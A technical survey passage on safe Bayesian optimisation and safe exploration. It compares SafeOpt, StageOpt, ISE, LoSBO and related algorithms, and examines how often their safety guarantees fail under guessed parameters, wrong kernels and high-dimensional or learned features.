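SafeOpt's rule of testing the widest interval is awkward when safety and reward are different quantities, because it makes little sense to compare the width of an interval for temperature, say, with one for the strength of a robot's grip. StageOpt, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, models safety and reward separately and works in two stages. It first tests only expanders, until none has an interval wider than ε. It then looks for the highest reward within the certified set, using GP-UCB or any other optimiser. StageOpt can also handle several safety functions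 at once, and an option must then clear every threshold.

In tests on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid of options, StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. StageOpt moved to the second stage in these tests once the set had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at most. This stopping rule does not compromise safety, but it removes the guarantee that the first stage covers the whole reachable set.

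Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to treat a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord to improve the patient's grip. The reward came from comparisons between one pattern and the next. The algorithm tested no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds, and after about 400 its patterns surpassed the best one a physician had found.

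The result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient, and the size of the true safe region is based on the physicians' judgement. The model also assumes that the patient's responses stay constant over the ten weeks, which is odd because the treatment is meant to improve them.

SafeOpt and StageOpt test where the interval is widest. The width measures uncertainty about that option, but growing the safe set requires learning which other options are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISE, an algorithm that chooses tests for this purpose. For any uncertified option z, it measures the uncertainty about whether z is safe by its entropy, which is highest when the chance is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. ISE tests the certified option that would, on average, reduce this entropy the most for any single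 z.

For example, suppose z has a 50% chance of being safe. The values of two certified clips each have a standard deviation of 1, as does the noise. The first clip's value has a correlation of 0.9 with f(z), and the second's has a correlation of 0.5. By Bottero and colleagues' formula, testing the first clip removes about 22% of the entropy, and testing the second removes about 6%. A rule based on interval width ranks the clips equally because their intervals are equally wide. ISE also accounts for some tests being noisier than others, which the width rule ignores.

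ISE uses the direct rule for certification, so it needs neither L nor a finite list of options. Not needing L is a practical advantage, because L is hard to estimate and StageOpt works poorly when the estimate is wrong. If L is too high, StageOpt may find no expanders near the threshold and stop. If L is too low, safety is at risk, and StageOpt also wastes tests on options far from the boundary because almost every certified option counts as an expander. On 100 random functions, ISE certified options at least as fast as StageOpt did with any value of L that Bottero and colleagues tried.

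The guarantee for ISE is weaker, however. If the certified set ever stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any level the user chooses, but the theorem does not guarantee that the set will by then contain everything reachable. SafeOpt has this guarantee because L alone determines what is reachable. Under the direct rule, what the learner can certify depends on the particular observations it has received, so there is no fixed set to compare the certified set with.

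### When the learner has to travel

A robot has to travel between tests, so it can get stuck in a place that is itself safe. The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), therefore visits only safe places that have a safe route in and a safe route back. In a simulation on real terrain data from Mars, it explored more than 80% of the area that a rover could safely reach and stayed out of a crater that the rover could not have climbed out of. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. SafeMDP needs a map divided into squares, whereas the SageMPC algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues plans continuous paths for vehicles whose dynamics are known. SageMPC can test any certified place whose interval is at least ε wide, so the vehicle doesn't have to cross the whole map to reach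 the place with the widest interval.

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can certify whole policies (rules for choosing actions) instead of places. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) first expands a set of safe policies and then looks for reward, much like StageOpt. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many plausible models of the dynamics and accept a policy only if it meets the safety limit in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is probably close to the true dynamics. The method needs no route back because someone resets the system after each episode. Its guarantee compares the final policy only with policies connected to the initial safe ones. The limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, so single episodes may exceed it. On a remote-controlled race car, the method improved on its starting policy and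 stayed within the limit, but the theorems do not cover the version used there, which relied on an ensemble of neural networks.

### What safe testing costs

The safe set grows slowly partly because L has to be chosen cautiously. In the following-distance example, the true slope was 0.05 points per metre. With L = 0.1 and perfect measurements, it takes six rounds to get from 40 metres away from the boundary to within 1 metre of it. With L = 0.5, each round covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, so it takes about 35 rounds.

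Worse, learning can stop altogether, as it did with the safe-only rule that Lindner and colleagues tested in all but one of their test problems. They had adapted that rule from methods that aim for a high reward at every step, and it did not try to expand the certified set, so their result is not a test of SafeOpt.

But looking for expanders would not always have helped. In their problem with irrelevant features, the correct answer depends on a feature that none of the nine clearly safe options has. Testing those nine gives no information about that feature, so the direct rule never certifies the answer. The Lipschitz rule also fails, because each of the nine clears the threshold by 1, the constant L is 1, and the answer is about 1.4 away. If the seed set contains only those nine options, no choice of safe tests can find the answer. A user who can influence the seed set should therefore include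 options that differ in every feature that might matter.

SafeOpt and StageOpt also test parts of the boundary that don't affect the decision. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, reduce this unnecessary testing with an add-on called GoOSE. It works with any ordinary optimiser, which suggests an option without considering safety. If GoOSE has already certified the option as safe, the test goes ahead. If not, GoOSE tests certified options that could help to certify the suggestion, so it expands the certified set only in directions relevant to the optimiser's suggestions. If it finds that it cannot certify the suggestion to the chosen accuracy, the optimiser suggests another.

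In the worst case, the suggestions lead GoOSE to explore every reachable option, and it has the same kind of sample bound as SafeMDP, including the factor for the number of reachable options. On average, GoOSE needed far fewer samples. To find a first safe path to a given destination on 800 random maps, it used about 40% as many as SafeMDP, which cannot take a destination into account. On terrain from 16 places on Mars, it used 30% as many.

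## How often do the safety promises fail in practice?

SafeOpt's safety proof requires a large enough confidence multiplier β, but most programs set β to a guess of 2, 3 or 4. Nobody knows the true f on a real machine, so the best evidence on how these guesses affect safety comes from simulations, where researchers can choose f and repeat a run thousands of times.

### What a multiplier of 2 does

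Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals alone, using 100 randomly generated functions on [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, gave the model the correct kernel, and checked whether the intervals μ(x) ± 2σ(x) contained the whole function. On average, the intervals missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

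The count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The maximum possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average is about 4,450, so the functions must have fallen roughly into two groups. The intervals hardly ever failed for most functions, but failed nearly every time for some.

The paper describes taking all the answers from options between 0 and 1 but checking the intervals over the whole range from −2 to 2, which may explain the misses. Far from any answer, the interval is 0 ± 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach values as high as 10. If the function rises above 2 there, the interval misses it whatever the answers were. These misses need not make SafeOpt unsafe, because its original form relies on the intervals only at options it has already certified.

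Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value and the Lipschitz constant L 10% above the function's steepest slope, so L was valid. They compared the guess β = 2 with the proved multiplier, computed from several values of the norm bound B. The last column is for LoSBO, their own algorithm, which does not need B for safety.

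| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that tested something unsafe | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final result, as a share of the best possible | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

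With β = 2, about 4% of runs tested something unsafe. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs did (about 29%). The versions with a proved multiplier had an allowed failure probability δ of 1%.

Much of the table follows from the formula for the proved multiplier, which is B plus a term for noise and so can never be smaller than B. A multiplier of 2 is provable only for functions with a norm below 2, and the functions here had a norm of 10. With the correct B, none of the million runs tested anything unsafe, although up to about 10,000 could have done so without violating the guarantee. But the proved multiplier often made the intervals too wide for SafeOpt to make any progress, and 30% of the runs never started exploring.

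Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this computable multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. It makes the program match the theorem, but the theorem's assumptions are unchanged, and someone still has to supply B.

### Why nobody can look up B

Engineers have no practical way to find B, the upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. Theory offers many formulas for the norm, but they all require the exact function, which is unknown. For common kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the frequencies in f, with rapid oscillations counting most. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has turned ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice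 as long as it depends on B.

Test results can show that the bound B on the norm is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, if two similar options have very different values, the norm must be large. However, no finite set of test results can rule out a narrow spike between the tested options, and such a spike can make the norm arbitrarily large.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an abrupt change, in a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the deviation slowly dies out, shrinking from 1 to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows without limit and reaches about 22,000 in the same number of steps. Because a change of only 0.0002 in a has such a large effect, a safety function based on the deviation has an enormous norm.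 The steepest changes probably lie near or beyond the constraint boundary, where a safe learner has the least data.

Setting B below the true norm is dangerous even when the average failure rate looks acceptable. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 0.86% of all runs included an unsafe test, below the 1% that δ allowed. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function that satisfies its assumptions, and the rate on the worst function was 13%. A hospital or robotics team has only one function and cannot know in advance whether it is one with a high failure rate.

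Guessing high doesn't solve the problem either. With B = 20, only twice the true norm, more than two-thirds of the runs never started exploring. A user who has no idea of the true norm also cannot tell whether 20 is above or below it.

### When the kernel is wrong

Even a correct multiplier fails if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a lengthscale four times as long as the one they used to generate the functions, so f changed much faster than the model predicted. They report unsafe tests in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, but each is more than nine times the 1% allowed.

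Setting the lengthscale to one-fifth of its true value mainly made the search less effective. Using a smooth kernel for functions from a rougher kernel family made hardly any difference as long as the lengthscale was right.

The lengthscale also affects whether a valid B exists. A function with a norm of 10 under one lengthscale can have an infinite norm under a longer one, and then no B is large enough. Choosing B first and adjusting the kernel later therefore makes little sense. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation adjusts the kernel as observations arrive, but theorems that cover this practice are only beginning to appear.

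Wrong settings have also caused safety violations outside simulations. In their review of work on real hardware, Stenger and colleagues mention a study that traced violations on an autonomous racing car to wrong Gaussian process settings. Many teams now keep the settings fixed during a run and choose short lengthscales and fairly rough kernels, which make the method more cautious. Stenger and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to choose these settings when the function is truly unknown.

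### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It needs the Lipschitz constant L and a number E that no error in an answer ever exceeds. After receiving the answer y for option x, it certifies every option x′ with

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line. The true value f(x) is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least h. This holds with certainty if L and E are valid. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified option to test next, but a bad kernel or a guessed β can now only waste tests, not weaken the guarantee. Users can therefore change β during a run.

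In the simulations, LoSBO never tested an unsafe option, nearly always started exploring, and found better options on average than SafeOpt did with the correct B. However, the conditions suited it well, because the researchers had calculated L from the true function and the errors were at most 0.01.

Unlike B, L has a plain meaning for engineers, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from tests doesn't solve the problem, because those tests would already have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding L is not trivial, though they report that one team has used the approach to tune a car's steering controller. The unstable system above is as much a problem for L as for B, because its safety function changes very abruptly.

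The error limit E is realistic for a sensor with a known maximum error, but much less so for people. In the driving clips, the threshold is 5 and L = 0.1 points per metre. If no rater ever differs from the panel's average by more than 1.5 points, a score of 8 certifies following distances up to 15 metres shorter. If raters can differ by 3 points, the same score certifies no shorter distance. If they can differ by 5, even a score of 10 certifies none. Asking more raters and averaging their scores doesn't reduce E, because LoSBO allows for all of them erring by the maximum amount in the same direction. One rater who presses the wrong key can also break the guarantee.

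Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering a value of E up to twice the true limit to avoid false alarms. An option exactly on the threshold is safe, but a noisy reading of it can fall below the threshold, and an operator might then stop the machine. If E is twice the true limit, no certified option can cause such a false alarm.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-best reachable option, because SafeOpt's proof doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they never encountered one in their experiments.

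### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues keep B but let an algorithm estimate it. Before each test, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the answers so far, up to noise. It sorts them by norm and sets B to one of the highest norms, roughly the 80th-highest with the paper's settings. A neural network trained on simulated runs makes its own estimate, which can raise B but not lower it. The algorithm also uses B to calculate a limit on how fast f can change, so it needs no separate L.

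The safety theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. Under either assumption, the user no longer guesses B but has to trust that the generator produces functions like the true one. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the true function is a single fixed function and that nobody can draw more examples from its source.

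The new guarantee is also weaker. In the experiments, the estimate of B could fail with a probability of 10% and the intervals with a probability of 1%, so the probability of a fully safe run was at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 89%. There is a further 1% risk that the 1,000 random functions were unrepresentative and this bound doesn't hold.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice, well within the permitted 10%. But the test was fairly easy, because the functions had norms of only 1 to 10. The generator adds up about 500 kernel bumps with random heights between −1 and 1, which gives a typical norm of about 13 before any data are collected. The first estimates of the norm bound B were therefore likely to be high enough regardless of the data. For a real function with a norm of 50, the same settings would give first estimates that are much too low, and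 the user has no more information for choosing the range of heights than for choosing B.

In more realistic tests, the researchers trained controllers in six standard simulated tasks, then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a moon-landing task, and let the algorithms adjust the controllers. The new method improved the controllers in all six tasks without an unsafe test. SafeOpt with a low B frequently violated the safety limit, which meant a crash in the landing task, and with a high B it usually explored little or stopped early. The new method also stayed safe for 30 rounds on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm balances upright.

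Part of this success comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested options. If f is smooth near the seed set and changes abruptly only in unsafe regions far away, a single norm for the whole space makes the learner needlessly cautious. A local norm lets it explore faster where the data suggest f is smooth.

### Simulating the noise or the whole function

Two other repairs use the scenario approach, a method from control engineering. It draws many random examples, finds the tightest bounds that contain them all, and calculates how likely a new draw from the same source is to fall outside those bounds.

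The usual proofs require large errors to be rare, which is not true of some radar measurements or network delays. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead simulates the noise many times and takes the largest simulated error as its limit. To be 99% confident that at most 1% of errors exceed the limit in every round, it needs 508 simulated errors in the first round and 966 in the tenth.

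This assumption is easier to check than most. A team can have many raters score the same few clips and see how widely the scores spread, although the spread may differ for clips nobody has scored. But the method still requires a known norm, so it does not address the main problem. It also gains little from repeated scores, because the formula for its multiplier adds up the worst-case errors as if they could all point the same way. However many times raters score a clip, its interval never shrinks below the error limit, which is about three points for bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one point.

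*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) simulates the safety function itself and needs neither B nor L. The user specifies a procedure for generating random functions. The algorithm draws functions from it, adjusts each one to agree with the answers so far, and takes the lowest and highest values at each option as its interval. These functions can include sudden jumps, so the method can represent cliffs, which other methods handle badly. In an example with 1,000 options, the standard theorem required 21,338 functions. A refinement that counts how many of the drawn functions touch the edge of the interval reduced this to 1,877.

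The central assumption is again that the true function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, both before the tests and after the distribution is updated with their results. This is easier to discuss than a value of B, because an engineer can look at a few dozen simulated functions and say whether they seem plausible. But that won't show whether dangerous cliffs are as common in the simulations as in reality. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

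Its safety guarantee applies to each test separately, whereas SafeOpt's covers the whole run. In the experiments, each test could have up to a 10% chance of being unsafe. Over 20 tests, that allows two unsafe ones on average, and if failures were independent, the chance of a fully safe run could be as low as 12%. The researchers tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 20 rounds and none was unsafe, but a true failure rate of 14% per round would still produce that result one time in twenty.

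With either the estimated norm or the simulated functions, the guarantee also becomes an average over the functions the user might face, whereas SafeOpt's δ holds for every function that satisfies the assumptions. In the runs with B = 2.5, the failure rate across all functions was 0.86%, which would satisfy an average limit of 1%, even though one of those functions failed 13% of the time.

### What practitioners reply

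Engineers who use these methods can point out that guessed values of the multiplier β have worked well for them. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware, 16 of which used safe exploration, on machines including quadrotors, legged robots and industrial drives. They accept that guessing β often voids the guarantee but say that a guessed value can still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

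This experience is compatible with the simulations. If each of the 16 studies had been a single run with the 3.95% failure rate that Fiedler and colleagues found for β = 2, the chance of no unsafe runs would have been 52%. A few dozen successful projects are therefore too few to tell whether a method fails once in 25 runs or once in 1,000. They do suggest that the worst functions in the simulations, with failure rates near 30%, are not typical of the machines people choose to tune.

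Engineers can also adjust β until a machine behaves well. Fiedler and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of safe exploration, because the trial runs used to find a good β can be unsafe. A β that worked on one robot may still be a reasonable first guess for a similar one, but safety then depends on how similar the robots are rather than on the theorem.

The strongest reply is that many failures do little harm. If a small robot falls and someone can stand it up again, the fall is just an unsuccessful test. Fiedler and colleagues agree that SafeOpt is the wrong tool in such cases, because a learner that accepts a few crashes can explore more freely and may find a better controller.

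Stenger and colleagues describe two alternatives for such cases. One allows a limited number of failures, and a team has used it on a climbing robot. The other records a crash only as a failed run, without a score, and the algorithm then avoids similar settings. Five of the hardware studies in the review used this second method. Neither method would be acceptable for choosing electrical stimulation for a patient.

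## Do the guarantees survive many dimensions and learned features?

Most examples so far describe an option by one or two numbers. A realistic description of a driving clip might need ten, such as the positions and speeds of several nearby cars, and a neural network's description of the same clip can have thousands. Extra dimensions increase the number of queries the proofs require. They also make it impossible to list and check every option the way SafeOpt does. Learned features also introduce an error, because f is never an exact linear function of them, and collecting more answers doesn't remove it.

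### How the query bound grows

The query bounds depend on dimension through the information gain γ. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, work out how fast γ grows for the common kernels, up to constant factors. Their argument for the Matérn family starts from a grid with M points along each of d axes. A function with norm 1 that is zero at every grid point cannot exceed a constant times M^(−ν) anywhere else, where ν measures how smooth the kernel's functions are. With unit noise, n answers can therefore pin down at most about

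Mᵈ + n × M^(−2ν)

separate things about f. A finer grid increases the first term and reduces the second, and the best compromise is around M = n^(1/(2ν+d)). This gives a growth rate of n^(d/(2ν+d)), which γ shares. With ten features, ν = 2.5 and a million queries, M is about 2.5, so a million answers are worth a grid with two or three points per axis.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the leftover between grid points shrinks much faster, and γ grows like (ln n)^(d+1)/(ln ln n)^d. Janz and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both kernels, so a better analysis of γ cannot improve these rates.

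For ten features and ν = 2.5, the earlier limit of Srinivas and colleagues grows like n^0.96, compared with n^0.67 for the new one. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) had already matched the new Matérn rate up to logarithmic factors. But its proof assumes that the basic functions that make up the kernel are all bounded by the same constant, and Janz and colleagues know of nobody who has verified this for either kernel.

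The argument of Prajapat and colleagues gives the bound n ≤ Cβ²γ/ε² on the number of safe tests. Since β² grows in proportion to γ, the bound grows like γ². For the linear kernel, every constant is known, so the table gives the bound itself, with the same settings as before (unit noise, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5). For the other two kernels, the theorems don't specify how the constants depend on d, so the table instead shows when n starts to grow faster than γ² and further queries begin to help, assuming γ follows its rate exactly.

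| Kernel | γ grows like | 2 features | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln n | 22,000 queries | 390,000 queries | 44 million queries |
| Squared-exponential | (ln n)^(d+1)/(ln ln n)^d | help from the start | help after 2 million | help after 10⁷¹ |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | n^(d/(5+d)) | help from the start | never help | never help |

"Never" applies to this proof, not to every learner. One of the two factors of γ comes from β, and it appears because the learner chooses queries based on earlier answers. Mason and colleagues avoid this factor by fixing the queries within each round, and show that MELK needs at most about γ/Δ² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel with ten features, that bound is finite, but halving the smallest gap multiplies it by 64. With 100 features, halving the gap multiplies the bound by about four trillion. A learner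 that reacts to every answer can't get the same improvement in general, since Janz and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lattimore that the width of its intervals must sometimes depend on γ.

### Searching without a grid

A grid of ten values for each of ten features has ten billion points, and SafeOpt would have to compute a confidence interval for every one before each test. The obstacle is computing time, since a larger grid hardly widens the intervals.

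*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutny and colleagues, 2019) presents LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. A fine grid along each line needs perhaps a thousand points, however many dimensions the space has. The method still converges to the global optimum.

Certification also takes fewer samples on a line. Restricted to a line, f is a function of one variable, and its norm is no larger than before. If the learner uses only samples from that line, γ grows as it would in one dimension. But covering a ten-dimensional space with parallel lines a tenth of its width apart takes a billion lines, so this approach is much better suited to finding one good option than to mapping the whole boundary. Even that search is slow. *BOIDS* (2024), which introduces a later line-based method, describes LineBO's results as uncompetitive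 with newer high-dimensional methods and suggests that LineBO's randomly chosen directions are partly responsible.

Fiedler and colleagues take another approach with LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO for moderately high-dimensional problems. LoSBO's safety rule needs only the Lipschitz constant L and the error limit E, so its proof is the same in any number of dimensions. But each test covers a smaller share of the space as the number of dimensions, d, grows. A good score shows that a ball around the tested option is safe, and halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2ᵈ. Covering a region with balls half its radius therefore takes at least 2ᵈ tests, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ in a hundred.

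### Adding up small functions

An additive model assumes that f is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few features, for example

f(x) = f₁(speed) + f₂(distance) + f₃(visibility).

When a model is a sum of parts, its information gain γ is at most the sum of the parts' gains. For the squared-exponential kernel with 100 features, a model with one part for each pair of features has 4,950 parts, so its γ grows at most like 4,950 × (ln n)³. Without this structure, the exponent in the bound would be 101 instead of 3.

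All the safety proofs still hold if f is a sum of functions of one feature each. If it isn't, the model can certify a dangerous input as safe without testing it. Suppose slow, distant clips score 9, fast, distant clips score 8, and slow, close clips score 7. A sum of one function of speed and one of distance has to predict 8 + 7 − 9 = 6 for fast, close clips, which is above the safety threshold of 5. The true score might be 2, because speed and closeness are much more dangerous together than separately. Adding functions of pairs of features fixes this case, but not one where the danger appears only when three conditions coincide.

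*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses additive kernels to tune several connected controllers at once. Its algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, replaces SafeOpt's search for expanders with a quicker rule that tests the most uncertain option near the edge of the certified set. This rule is equivalent to the expander search only under a geometric condition. Otherwise, it is a heuristic.

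The additive structure does not reduce the number of tests required by their theorem on expanding the safe set. The theorem requires enough tests to cover the reachable region in every coordinate, so the numbers for the separate coordinates multiply. If each parameter ranges over one lengthscale, and the target uncertainty is half the prior standard deviation of a single part, the theorem requires 5⁶ = 15,625 tests with six parameters and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, with ten. Prajapat and colleagues' argument would keep the reduction from additive structure for a learner that tests only options with wide intervals, because dimension enters their bound only through γ.

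In simulations with two, six and ten parameters, neither SafeCtrlBO nor the rival safe methods broke a safety threshold. An optimiser that ignored safety did so in 63% of its tests on the ten-parameter problem. The researchers then tuned the six settings of a real electric motor, in five runs of 100 tests. SafeCtrlBO found the best settings of any method, but violated thresholds 39 times. Most of these violations involved performance targets, such as how quickly the motor settles, and none broke the hard limit on control-signal energy. The motor was not harmed, but the algorithm had certified that those settings would meet the thresholds, so the violations are evidence that its intervals were too narrow. The experiment also provides little evidence about low-order structure, because its kernel included interactions among all six settings.

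### When f nearly fits the features

Suppose f differs from some linear function of the features by at most ζ at every option. MELK's theorem allows for this approximation error, but it then makes no promise about options in a band around the threshold. Without regularisation, the band extends on either side by at most

4ζ(2 + √d).

On a scale from −1 to 1 with ζ = 0.01, this comes to 0.14 for two features, 0.21 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. On the raters' scale from 0 to 10, an approximation error of 0.05 points with a hundred features leaves every clip with a true score between 2.6 and 7.4 unsettled, no matter how many queries the learner makes.

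A cautious user can raise the threshold by the width of the band and have MELK return only the options it has declared safe, so that every returned option is safe. With 100 features, however, only clips that score above about 9.8 are guaranteed to be returned.

The √d arises because small errors on the tested options can add up in a prediction for another option. Suppose there are 100 features and the learner tests 100 options, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each test reveals one weight with an approximation error of up to 0.01, which, unlike noise, does not average out over repeated tests. The learner then predicts f for an option with all 100 features equal to 0.1, a vector of the same length as the others. This prediction sums a tenth of each weight, so if every error is 0.01 with the same sign, it is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times the error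 of a single test. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the prediction error from approximation to ζ√(xᵀA⁻¹x), and the best choice of query shares keeps the square root at or below √d.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In 64 dimensions, there are 2,112 unit vectors for which the product xᵀx′ of any two different vectors is between −1/8 and 1/8. Let these be the options, and let f be 0 for all of them except one, z, where it is −0.08. The linear function −0.08 × zᵀx is exactly right at z and off by at most 0.01 everywhere else, so ζ is only 0.01. But testing any other option doesn't show which one is z. If the threshold is −0.04, the learner has to test the options one by one until it finds the unsafe one, as with the narrow pocket that makes bisection fail.

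Despite such examples, nearly correct features remain useful unless the learner needs errors well below ζ√d. MELK's theorem shows that a learner that tolerates errors of a few times ζ√d can manage with about as many queries as if the model were exact. The example doesn't rule out a better theorem, since z lies only 0.04 below the threshold, while MELK's band for 64 features is 0.40 wide on each side. A team with few clips can also rate each one separately. This classifies any clip that isn't exactly on the threshold, whatever ζ is, but gives up the advantage of having features.

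The user also has to know ζ, the largest error over all options, including untested ones. Test clips show the typical error, which can be small even when the model has a large error in some rare situation. If kernels replace the finite list of features, √γ roughly replaces √d in the width of the band.

### Features that keep learning

Many practical systems train a neural network on the answers they collect and use its internal features to choose the next query. The proofs for linear and kernel models don't cover this. In one example, 100 clips all fall just short of the threshold, and each is scored once with unit noise. The model has one feature, equal to 1 for some clips and −1 for the others. If someone fixes this feature before the scores arrive, the estimated weight typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. With λ = B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the interval for each clip is ±0.42, so the learner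 rightly certifies nothing.

If a network learns the feature from the scores, it can set the feature to 1 for every clip that happened to score above the threshold and to −1 for the rest. The estimated weight then rises to about 0.79, but the interval is still ±0.42 because its width depends only on the features, which are still 1 and −1. The learner certifies about 50 clips as safe, although none of them are.

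Retraining invalidates the betting argument behind the interval. That argument requires each option's features to be fixed before the noise occurs, but retraining changes the features of old clips using data that already contain the noise. Retraining also changes the kernel, so the old bound B on the norm may no longer hold.

Deep kernels, which compare a network's outputs instead of the raw inputs, have the same problem while the network is still training. Mason and colleagues also mention a 2020 method by Ha and others that maps a level set with a Bayesian neural network. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the prediction varies. This spread is not the σ(x) in the theorems, so multiplying it by a β proved for σ(x) gives no guarantee.

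One can restore the proof by training the network on one batch of answers, freezing it, and computing intervals only from later answers. The features are then fixed before the noise in those answers is drawn. However, each retraining needs its own share of δ, and the intervals must be rebuilt from new answers, so this approach requires more data. The approximation error ζ also remains.

### Freezing everything but the last layer

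In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) fix the features from the start. They first train a recurrent network, a neural network that updates an internal state at every time step, to learn how a plant behaves. During operation, only the weights of its last layer change. The plant's output is a linear function of the internal state, so the linear interval applies, with a multiplier of the same form as that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The time per update depends on the number of last-layer weights, not on the number of measurements collected.

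The controller plans several steps ahead and accepts only plans whose whole output interval stays within the permitted range. While exploring, it favours plans that pass through states where this interval is wide. It stops exploring when the cost of the best cautious plan is close to that of the best optimistic plan, which assumes that uncertain states are permissible. At that point, more knowledge could hardly reduce the cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output stays within its limits throughout, exploration ends after a finite time, and the final performance is close to that of a controller given the true weights. In a simulated district heating system, the controller kept to the limits and saved nearly as much money as one with full knowledge.

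The guarantee depends on ζ being 0. The proof assumes that the frozen network's internal dynamics are correct and that the plant's output is exactly linear in the network's internal state. If a leaking pipe changes the system in a way that isn't reflected in the internal state, no last-layer weights can describe the change, and the interval doesn't account for the resulting error. The user must also supply a limit on how far the initial weights are from the true ones, which plays the role of B. Freezing the features solves the problem of retraining but leaves approximation error as the main risk.

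### Learning a boundary from demonstrations

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, avoid unsafe tests by asking for demonstrations. The demonstrator moves a robot from a given start to a given goal along the shortest route that avoids an obstacle unknown to the learner. The route touches the constraint boundary wherever it bends tightly around the obstacle, so one demonstration reveals several boundary points and the direction the boundary faces at each.

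The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to these points and draws several plausible boundaries from it. On each boundary, it finds the point where the model's uncertainty is highest. It then chooses a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the next route will probably pass close by. In simulations with a quadcopter, the learned boundary classified 99.2% of 27,000 random points correctly, compared with 94.2% when starts and goals were random. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles.

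The "high dimensions" in the title are mainly those of the robots' states. The quadcopter's state has twelve numbers, but its obstacle is in three-dimensional space, where the Gaussian process has to learn the boundary. The exception is a seven-joint robot arm, whose boundary has to be learned in seven dimensions. The method produced a better boundary than random sampling there too, but the researchers give no accuracy figure because seven dimensions are hard to sample.

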